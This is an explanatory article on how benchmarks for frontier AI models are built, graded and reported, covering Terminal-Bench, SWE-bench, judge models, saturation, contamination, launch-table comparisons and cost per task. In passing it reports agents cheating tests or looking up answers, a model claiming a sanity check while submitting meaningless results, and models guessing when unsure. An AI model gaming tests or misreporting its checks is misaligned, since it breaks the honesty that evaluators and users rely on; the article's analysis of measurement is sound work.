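# Benchmarks used to compare frontier AI models, and how they shape perceived progress

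## What is a benchmark, and how does one produce a score?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers or actions. The benchmarks that make the news mostly test large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Their developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others) publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and reporters rely on those scores because they have few other ways to compare models. Evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, also publish scores. Two that come up often are Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and Epoch AI, a research group.

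In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, an early mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. Most disputes about benchmarks concern how well the score measures the phenomenon.

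### One task from start to finish

Terminal-Bench tests agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a terminal, files or a browser. Stanford researchers and the Laude Institute develop it with outside contributors. One task in its first version, from 2025, is a routine laboratory analysis. The agent receives a file with a Raman spectrum, a record of light intensity, and must fit curves to two known peaks.

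A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions and runs its steps. Here the harness was Terminus, which the Terminal-Bench team kept simple to avoid favouring any one model. Terminus gives the model only a terminal window. The model reads the instruction and replies with keystrokes, Terminus types them in, and the model sees the result. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of time.

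In the spectrum task, the file lists wavelengths in nanometres, but scientists usually give the positions of such peaks in wavenumbers (cm⁻¹). In the run that the Terminal-Bench team described, the model looked for the peaks at the wavenumber positions without converting the units. The fit ran without an error but returned meaningless values, including negative peak heights and enormous widths. The model's output announced a sanity check, but the model did not detect the problem and submitted the result.

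In Harbor, the framework that runs newer versions of Terminal-Bench, a test script that comes with each task inspects what the agent left behind once it finishes. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, the script writes a number to a small file, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Since version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, the script has run in a separate container (a sealed-off virtual computer). The Terminal-Bench team explains that this closes off many ways for an agent to cheat the tests. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so an agent that converted the units correctly but got one peak wrong would get the same zero as the agent that never noticed the units.

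The published score is an average of these ones and zeros. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the procedure for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the version in use in late 2026: 66 tasks, three attempts at each, in a harness named mini-swe-agent, with at most 500 steps per attempt. That makes 198 attempts, each worth about half a percentage point. The resulting figure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs:

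pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where pᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is the number of attempts across all tasks. A pass@1 of 80% can mean that a model always solves four fifths of the tasks, or that it solves every task four times out of five. For someone who wants to hand over work unsupervised those are very different models. Some tests therefore use a stricter measure, pass^5, which credits a task only when all five attempts succeed. The first model would still score 80% on it and the second about 33%.

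A model's score also depends on its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it may think before it answers. Raising it increases both the score and the cost. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was tested on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It scored 36% with no thinking budget and 78% with a budget of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). A chart that labels the model only "Claude Sonnet 4.5" could accurately show either score.

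### Four ways of grading

The simplest grader compares an answer with a key. For multiple-choice questions, Artificial Analysis instructs the model to finish with a line such as "Answer: A", and a search pattern extracts the letter, taking the last match in case the model corrected itself. This takes little compute, and anyone who repeats it on the same output gets the same grade. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact matching only suits questions with one short right answer, which excludes most of what people do at work. When answers are short but free-form, evaluators now often ask a second model whether two expressions, such as 3/2 and 1.5, mean the same thing.

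Automated tests grade code and the work of agents that change files or settings. They accept any method that produces a working result, so nobody has to predict how a model will approach the task. But the tests can be wrong. Artificial Analysis ran SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, with a 60-second limit until September 2026, when the company raised the limit to 300 seconds because correct but slow programs had counted as failures. That change could raise some scores without any improvement in the models.

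Reports, legal memos and medical advice have no test suite, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria, and another model (the judge) checks whether the output meets each one. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks on long professional documents and 1,275 criteria. In Artificial Analysis' version, the judge is given the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the name of the model that wrote the answer. The headline score is the share of attempts that meet every criterion for the task. This standard is strict enough that the leader in early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored only 33.2%.

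Rubrics make it possible to grade open-ended work automatically, sometimes very accurately. For *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on cleaning up after a computer break-in, a security expert graded a sample of the same work without seeing the judges' marks. The expert's scores and the judges' correlated at 0.96, and the judges were slightly stricter. However, this result comes from one expert in one field, with a detailed rubric. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that agreement with people varies with the task and the human raters' expertise, and that judges recognise and favour their own writing. Judges also tend to give longer answers higher marks regardless of quality. Artificial Analysis spreads the grading of some tests over judges from three developers, which reduces favouritism towards one model family but not biases that all three judges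 share.

The last method compares outputs instead of scoring each one separately. A judge, human or model, sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one, and a statistical procedure turns many such verdicts into an Elo rating, like those of chess players. Nobody has to write an answer key, and the judge can respond to qualities that a checklist misses. But the rating is purely relative, so the higher-rated of two models may still be wrong most of the time. The judge may also choose an output for reasons other than quality. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists several studies in which model judges preferred whichever response came first.

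### Saturation, contamination and validity

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. For example, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the Terminal-Bench team measured 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 78.9% for its Claude Opus 4.8, a gap of 4.9 points. On the harder version 3.0, in mid-2026, the same two models, unchanged, scored 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the effect statistically with a toy model, in which a score of 50% on a hard mathematics test locates a model on Epoch AI's ability scale to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4.

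*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks were highly saturated. It divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, and treated a smaller ratio as greater saturation. The count is probably somewhat high, because the formula measures only how close together the top models' scores are, and they can also be close together at the low end of a test that is still far too hard for all of them.

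Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. Problems from competitions such as the AIME circulate on the web with worked solutions, so a model trained after the contest may reproduce a memorized answer while appearing to derive it. Benchmark authors can plant a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and filter out pages containing it, but this works only if developers do the filtering. Agents with internet access can also look up answers during the test. The Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public.

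The usual defence is a held-out test set, whose tasks or answers the benchmark's owner keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. One example is AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated multi-week office projects. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its overall index to 40%, expressly to make the index harder to game. However, Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter, but the result is plausible because a model can get better at a type of question without memorising the answers.

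A benchmark can be fresh, private and correctly graded and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues use the AIME as an example. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is therefore decent evidence of skill at competition problems but poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers, and reporting it as "mathematical ability" conflates the two. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

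### Developers' results and evaluators' results

A developer's score for its own model often differs from an evaluator's score for the same model, frequently for mundane reasons. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies faults in the services through which testers access a model as the largest source of errors, and says the choice of harness has a huge effect on agent tests, particularly for weaker models. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and it traced the mismatch to its own computers, which shut down a task the moment it exceeded its allotted resources. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

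Outright inflation of scores seems less common than one might suspect. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a science test, with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and most agreed closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, mentions cases in which models did worse in independent testing than their developers had reported. Both findings can be true because GPQA is a short question-and-answer test with little to adjust, whereas an agent test leaves the tester to choose the harness, time limit, computing resources and reasoning effort. Applying the same choices to every model makes the comparison fairer, but a developer that tunes them to its own model may come closer to measuring the model's best performance.

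### The headline tests so far

For several years the standard benchmark was MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. By 2024 it no longer separated the leading models, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o about one point apart. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the gap between them was nine points, but by early 2026 the top 15 models on that test were within just over four points of one another, according to Stanford HAI. Attention had meanwhile moved to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and to competition mathematics. Models outgrew the mathematics tests fastest. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023 and 1% on Epoch AI's mock AIME. OpenAI's o1 reached 73% on the mock AIME in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025. By then, several rivals were above 80%. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and the programming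 test LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026, and GPQA Diamond in September 2026.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, was the most prominent test of 2025. The best model went from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026, partly because its graders rejected correct repairs. The tests of 2026 mostly involve agents doing longer tasks, and they also become outdated quickly. For example, Artificial Analysis adopted Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June and replaced it in September. Agent tasks make up five of the nine tests in the company's current index and 60% of its weight.

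Other measures aim to be broader than these tests of particular skills. The ARC Prize Foundation builds puzzles meant to test general intelligence, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, expresses a model's ability as a length of working time. The table gives one example of each kind of measure in use in late 2026.

| Kind of measure | Example | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | FrontierCode 2.0 | Average score on 132 changes to open-source projects; a change that fails an essential check scores zero |
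| General intelligence | ARC-AGI-3 | Score in unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the model must work out |
| Time horizon | METR's 50% time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time |
| Human preference | Arena | Rating from people's blind votes between two models' answers |
| Composite index | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | Weighted average of results on nine benchmarks |

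## Which benchmarks do developers report, and how is the commercial race followed through them?

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a launch post and a system card. The launch post is for customers and the press, and its table compares the new model's scores with those of older models and rivals. The system card is a longer technical report, mostly about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, groups capability tests under headings such as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI uses these tests to judge whether the model's abilities in each area are High or Critical, two of the company's risk levels. Outsiders follow the commercial race mainly through the launch tables and the rankings that evaluators publish within days.

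### Four launches in three weeks

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google followed a day later with Gemini 4 Neon, a faster model than Carbon. The table below lists the benchmarks reported with each launch, grouped by subject. The Fable column comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the Carbon column from a Google DeepMind product page. The Astra and Neon columns are shorter because they list only the tests mentioned in two news summaries: Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) and AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026).

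| Subject | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 | FrontierSWE v2, SWE-sweep, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 | – |
| Science and mathematics | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, protein binder design | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, RiemannBench | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Vals Science Index | – |
| Office and professional work | AutomationBench, AA-Briefcase v1.1, Remote Labor Index | AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Vending-Bench 2 | Agents' Last Exam, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | AutomationBench, Legal Research Bench, Tax Agent Bench |
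| Computer use and search | OSWorld 2.1, WANDR | OSWorld 2.1 | – | – |
| Cybersecurity | CyScenarioBench, CVE Rediscovery | CWE-bench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro | – | – |
| Images | Chartography | Chartography, Blueprint-Bench 2 | – | – |
| Other | Humanity's Last Exam, RoboDojo Sim | GraphWalks | LifeVal | Agent Arena |
| Composite indexes | – | Artificial Analysis Index, Vals Index | – | Artificial Analysis Index, Vals Index |

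The three companies reported 32 different benchmarks in total. The only one that all three reported was Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which gives agents scientific research tasks. Anthropic and Google reported five cybersecurity tests between them, with none in common.

Companies tend to do well in their own benchmark tables. Carbon leads on 14 of the 17 tests in Google's table, and an older Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, leads on another. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new Claude models lead on 13 of the 15 score lines in Anthropic's table (one benchmark has two lines), and Claude Opus 5.5 leads on another.

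Much of this is due to timing, because each company compares its new model with whatever rivals have already released, and Fable 5.2 was not out when Google announced Carbon. But the totals also overstate some of the wins. Carbon leads by one point or less on three benchmarks. Three of the Claude wins are only over other Claude models, because the table has no OpenAI or Google score for those benchmarks. Carbon has a score on seven of Anthropic's 14 benchmarks, and Fable 5.2 leads on six of those, which is still a good result. The missing scores may not be deliberate, since Google was still restricting access to Carbon on 9 November and outsiders had little chance to test it.

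### Where the rivals' scores come from

Anthropic's and Google's tables share five benchmarks and four models, so 20 scores can be compared. Thirteen are identical to the decimal, including every score for Carbon and every score on FrontierSWE and AutomationBench. The companies probably took these from the same public leaderboards or from each other's announcements. Google attributes its Terminal-Bench results to Artificial Analysis.

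The other seven scores differ, and two of the differences change which model is ahead. On OSWorld 2.1, in which a model operates a computer, Google's table lists Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 at 76.8%, behind Carbon's 81.5%. Anthropic's table lists Fable 5.1 at 83.5%, ahead of Carbon. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trails Carbon in Google's table (63.3% to 64.8%) but leads it in Anthropic's (68.1% to 64.8%).

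A comparison of the September launch figures by the software company Vellum gives another figure for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, 64.6%. The baseline matters because OpenAI announced in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had set a new record on the test, nine percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. The new score would be roughly 72%, 74% or 77%, depending on the baseline. Anthropic had reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on the test, so OpenAI's claim holds when one evaluator runs both models, but readers could not have told this from the two launch tables.

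There is no clear pattern of companies understating their competitors' scores. Google and Anthropic disagree on five scores for Claude models. Google's figure is higher for three of them, but by less than two points each time. For the other two, both for Fable 5.1, Google's figure is lower by 9.3 and 6.7 points.

One possible cause is the safeguards on Fable models. When a question about biology or cybersecurity looks risky, an automatic filter passes it to a less capable Claude model. Customers who connect their own software to Fable must switch on this fallback themselves, and a tester who leaves it off will record refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* found that in June 2026 Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, ranked at or near the top where the older Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and lower where testers counted refusals as failures. The size of the effect varied.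 On evaluator Vals AI's test suite, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74% with refusals counted as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it refused 9% and still set a record of 53%.

The same problem affects OpenAI's main comparison in November. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests multistep professional work, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI added that Fable's leaderboard result excluded nine tasks that a fallback model had handled. Readers can't tell from the published gap whether including those tasks would have raised or lowered Fable's score.

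### What the footnotes change

Some of the most useful information in a launch table is in the footnotes. In Anthropic's table, the cybersecurity and protein-design rows show scores for Mythos 5.2 instead of Fable 5.2. Mythos is the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations. A customer who buys Fable for security work will not get the model that scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench. According to a second footnote on that row, each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the 15-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber means very little. Anthropic also ran the robotics test, RoboDojo Sim, itself.

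Reasoning effort is another source of unequal comparisons. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at the Xhigh setting, and Carbon scored 41.1% at Medium. Fable also has a higher setting, Max, but Franzen, citing the system card, reported that it raised the average cost to $44.70 per task and scored lower than Xhigh. Anthropic therefore printed its model's better result, as most developers would, next to a rival's result from the middle of its range. Readers can't tell from the table whether more effort would have helped Carbon.

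OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September shows how much a harness can affect a score. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and declared the benchmark saturated. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, explained that the model reached 99.9% with an adapter specific to OpenAI's models, which preserves their hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every developer. Vellum reported that the launch table listed Anthropic's Opus 5 at 30.2%. Opus 5 could not have used OpenAI's adapter, so the fairer comparison is between 62.7% and 30.2%. Astra's score is still about twice that of Opus 5, which is a big advance, but it is far from saturating the benchmark.

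### Which tests drop out

The contents of the tables also change quickly. The benchmarks Anthropic reported when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 included GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to a copy of the results by the software vendor CodingFleet. None of these three is in the November table. FrontierCode appears in both sets of results, but in a new version in November.

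Developers have good reason to drop a saturated test. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 94.5% and 93.0% on GPQA Diamond, and scores that close don't help a customer choose between models. But a developer could also drop a test because a competitor is winning it, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, were among the tests that OpenAI put first in September. Neither is in Anthropic's November table or Google's table for Carbon. OpenAI had reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, so Anthropic and Google could have left them out for either reason.

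Companies sometimes leave out results that favor them. Anthropic omitted the Artificial Analysis index, although Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 with 65 points. Google put the index, on which Carbon led by one point, at the top of its table. OpenAI's competitors publish its weak results, and so does Vellum, whose comparison of launch figures has GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, well behind Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

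Developers increasingly report achievements alongside benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours, solutions to two problems in black hole physics, and three working electronic devices. OpenAI likewise mentioned in its September post that its model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Such achievements do not saturate, and they are often more impressive than another point on a benchmark, but they are no use for ranking models because each company picks its own and competitors rarely try the same ones.

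### Rankings and headlines

Evaluators now publish almost as fast as developers. Artificial Analysis published *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on the day of Neon's release. It reported that the model scored 61 and ranked third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google quoted the same score and rank in its announcement. Artificial Analysis must have tested the model before the public could use it.

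By then Fable 5.2 led the index at 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, Neon at 61, Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59. Small gaps in such a list deserve some suspicion, if only because rounding can make a much smaller lead look like one point. For example, on its separate index for coding agents, Artificial Analysis gave Neon 59 and Carbon 55 but described the difference as three points.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index in September, so Fable 5's score of 64.9 in June can't be directly compared with Fable 5.2's 65 in November. Fable 5.1 has only 49 on the new version in Google's table, so the similar scores of Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 don't show that Anthropic made no progress in those five months.

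An evaluator's report is often more informative than its ranking. OpenAI presented the GPT-6.2 models as better at coding, but on Artificial Analysis' coding index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor. Most of that drop came from a single test, on which Sol scored 14 points lower because it more often left key facts out of its answers. Artificial Analysis also found that when the models did not know the answer to a factual question, Astra guessed 59% of the time and Sol 55%.

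Little of this detail reaches the headlines. On 10 November the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the release of Fable 5.2 under the title *全球最强AI模型* (2026), which means "The world's strongest AI model". A day later, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) was based entirely on one check of a leaderboard with 55 tasks. Within a week GPT-6.2 Astra had taken that lead with 1,318. The broader headline held up better, since Fable 5.2 kept first place on the Intelligence Index after both of the later launches.

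Headlines can also overstate a result. *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026), a report on the large Chinese news site 凤凰网, has two headlines. According to the page title, OpenAI's model beats Fable 5.2 on benchmarks at 5% of the cost. The headline above the article limits this to one test, as OpenAI's own claim did. The caveat about the nine missing tasks is in the body.

Evaluators also write headlines about benchmark results. On the day Fable 5 came out in June, Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made data, published *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). The same page shows Fable 5 in second place on another Mercor benchmark, APEX-Agents. It scored 45.0% (±4.1 points), behind Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 49.6% (±3.9 points). Those ranges overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

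Companies seem well aware of how this works. *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1*, from the industry newsletter Latent Space, described the weeks before the launch of GPT-6 Astra as a familiar window in which rivals rush out models to "take the narrative". When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it told reporters that the model beat all existing ones by a substantial margin on a wide range of tasks. Fortune (2025) noted that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared an internal "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, though an OpenAI executive denied that the launch was a direct result. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported a similar claim from Meta in July 2026, that Muse Spark 1.1 surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

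### Cost per task as a second ranking

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gaps between the top models had narrowed and that competition was shifting towards cost and reliability. November's launches fit that description. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results with fewer output tokens. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Google's model as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost.

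Developers charge by the token, so the simplest comparison is between price lists. In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, Forlini (2026) treated the release of Fable 5.2 as a move in a price war ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. Anthropic had cut its price by 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which undercut GPT-6 Astra. The advantage lasted eight days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, as Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

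List prices are misleading when models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable at High effort cost an average of $6.72 per task, while Opus at Max effort cost $12.82 for a nearly identical score. Evaluators therefore publish cost per task, the average price of the tokens a model uses on one benchmark task. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, three of the leading models differ much more in cost per task than in score.

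| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | $6.44 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | $7.76 | 36 |

Fable 5.2 costs about four times as much as Neon for four more points, and was the most expensive of the 73 models in the cost ranking. Cost matters even more when comparing coding agents, because their scores are almost level. Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $12.61, and Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47. Each model ran in its own developer's harness, so a buyer is comparing complete products.

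Cost-per-task comparisons depend on the price, the effort setting and the source. Artificial Analysis calculated Carbon's $7.76 from the standard price, but Google was selling Carbon at half price until 30 November. On the day Neon came out as the cheaper model, a customer would have paid roughly $3.90 per task for Carbon and $6.44 for Neon. Artificial Analysis put Neon 17% below Carbon at the highest effort settings. When both ran at the "high" setting, it put Neon more than 50% below Carbon, while Google's own figure was 32%.

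Several companies can lead at the same time when models are compared on cost as well as score. After the GPT-6.2 launch, Anthropic had the highest score on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI had most of the models on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task, and Anthropic and Meta had the rest. Meta's small model, Muse Ember, had matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 points for a third of the cost per task, and Artificial Analysis called it the cheapest model with that score. For most customers, this is more useful than knowing which model is first, because they have little reason to pay for the highest-scoring model to do work such as sorting invoices.

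### Do scores move customers and investors?

Benchmark scores probably have some commercial effect, but the public evidence is thin. For investors, the closest evidence comes from the launch of Meta's first Muse Spark model on 8 April 2026. VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* (2026) reported, second-hand, that Meta's shares rose by about 7 to 9%. This is only one company on one day, and the model was also the first product of a laboratory whose leader Meta had spent $14.3 billion to recruit, so investors may have been relieved to see any competitive model. Isolating the effect of scores would require comparing many launches, with results both better and worse than the market had expected, and subtracting the movement of other technology shares on the same days.

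In 2025, the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on future events, ran contracts on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a given month. It settled them by the ranking on Arena, the leaderboard built on people's votes, so changes in the ranking moved the contracts' prices by design. Those price changes do not show that bettors believed the top model was the most useful one.

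Developers publish statements from customers, such as the 12 on Google's page for Gemini 4. Each refers to the customer's own tests or evaluations, and none mentions a public benchmark. The file-storage company Box reported a 14% improvement in accuracy over Gemini 3.1 Pro. The financial software company Kepler found that Gemini 4 matched more than 99% of the figures in its analysts' models. Google chose the quotations, so they don't show how good the model is, but they are modest evidence that large customers test models on their own work before they commit. Public scores may matter mostly earlier, when a company chooses three or four models to test. That is a guess, but it would explain why developers care so much about small leads on benchmarks that the customers they quote don't mention.

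Some individuals do the same on a smaller scale. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and publishes the pictures along with their cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's most elaborate pelican cost 89 cents, nearly eight times as much as the one it drew at high effort.

### Who builds the benchmarks, and who pays?

Many of the benchmarks in the launch tables belong to companies with a commercial interest in AI. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Cognition is a customer of the developers it ranks, because Devin runs on their models, but it also competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell their own coding agents. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra included a statement praising the model's performance in Devin. AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for automating office tasks.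 Mercor and Surge AI, the company behind GDP.pdf, sell data to AI developers, so a test that exposes a model's weakness may also help them sell the data to fix it.

These interests also have some benefit for the tests. Cognition has good reason to check whether a model writes code that a software project would accept, because its own product depends on models that can. It is also at least mildly reassuring that Fable 5.2, from a direct competitor in coding agents, leads on FrontierCode in Anthropic's table.

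Payments from a developer to an evaluator are more worrying. The best-known case is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, as Vellum noted. When the arrangement became widely known in January 2025, Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch AI's composite index. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis launched MKA, a benchmark for office work with complicated visual files, in partnership with Google DeepMind.

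Sponsoring a benchmark has not always put the sponsor's model first. On MKA, Artificial Analysis measured 57% for Fable 5.2, 56% for Neon and 54% for Carbon. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI ran every model with the same harness and at maximum effort. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, so Epoch AI was willing to publish a result well below a competitor's for OpenAI, which had paid for the test.

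Even so, a developer that can read some of the problems learns what kind of mathematics the test contains, and can prepare a model for it without training on any of the questions. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on that tier, against 88% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's models were also solving open research problems by then, so real ability could easily account for the gap. The scores alone cannot show whether access to the problems contributed, a doubt that would not arise with a benchmark that had no sponsor.

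Evaluators also depend on developers for more than funding. To publish a ranking on launch day, Artificial Analysis needs access to the model before its release, and the developer decides who gets it. An evaluator known for harsh reports might fear losing early access, though Artificial Analysis' unflattering coding results for GPT-6.2 suggest that it does not soften its reports much. Testing is also expensive. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million output tokens during the Intelligence Index, which would cost $11,000 at list price, not counting the 28 billion input tokens. A company that sells data about models can recover that cost. A university group that wanted to check the rankings after each of November's launches would need a large grant, or free access from the developers whose claims it was checking.

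## How do software-engineering benchmarks work, and why did OpenAI drop SWE-bench Verified?

SWE-bench and its faults heavily influenced the newer coding tests in November's launch tables. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its problems from GitHub, a website where programmers develop open-source software together. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue. A programmer with a solution submits it as a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. Pull requests often include tests, short programs that check how the code behaves. A resolved issue can therefore provide a problem, a known solution and a way to check it.

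### One SWE-bench task

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and threw out any pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

A model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project as it stood before the fix. It has to change the code to resolve the issue, and it never sees the tests that will grade it. The grading software then runs two sets of tests:

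- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed.
- Regression tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else. The median task has 51 of these.

The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the human fix changed about 33. Much of the difficulty is finding those lines. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out some files, and the model had to write its fix after reading them once, rather than working as an agent. Even when the researchers gave it the right files, it resolved only 4.8%.

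This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular fix, usually their own, and SWE-bench uses those tests to judge every other possible fix.

### How Verified became the standard

OpenAI found early on that some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to show what the tests required, and some tests failed only because of how the computer was set up. All three faults make models look weaker than they are. This mattered beyond marketing because OpenAI was using coding tests to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous.

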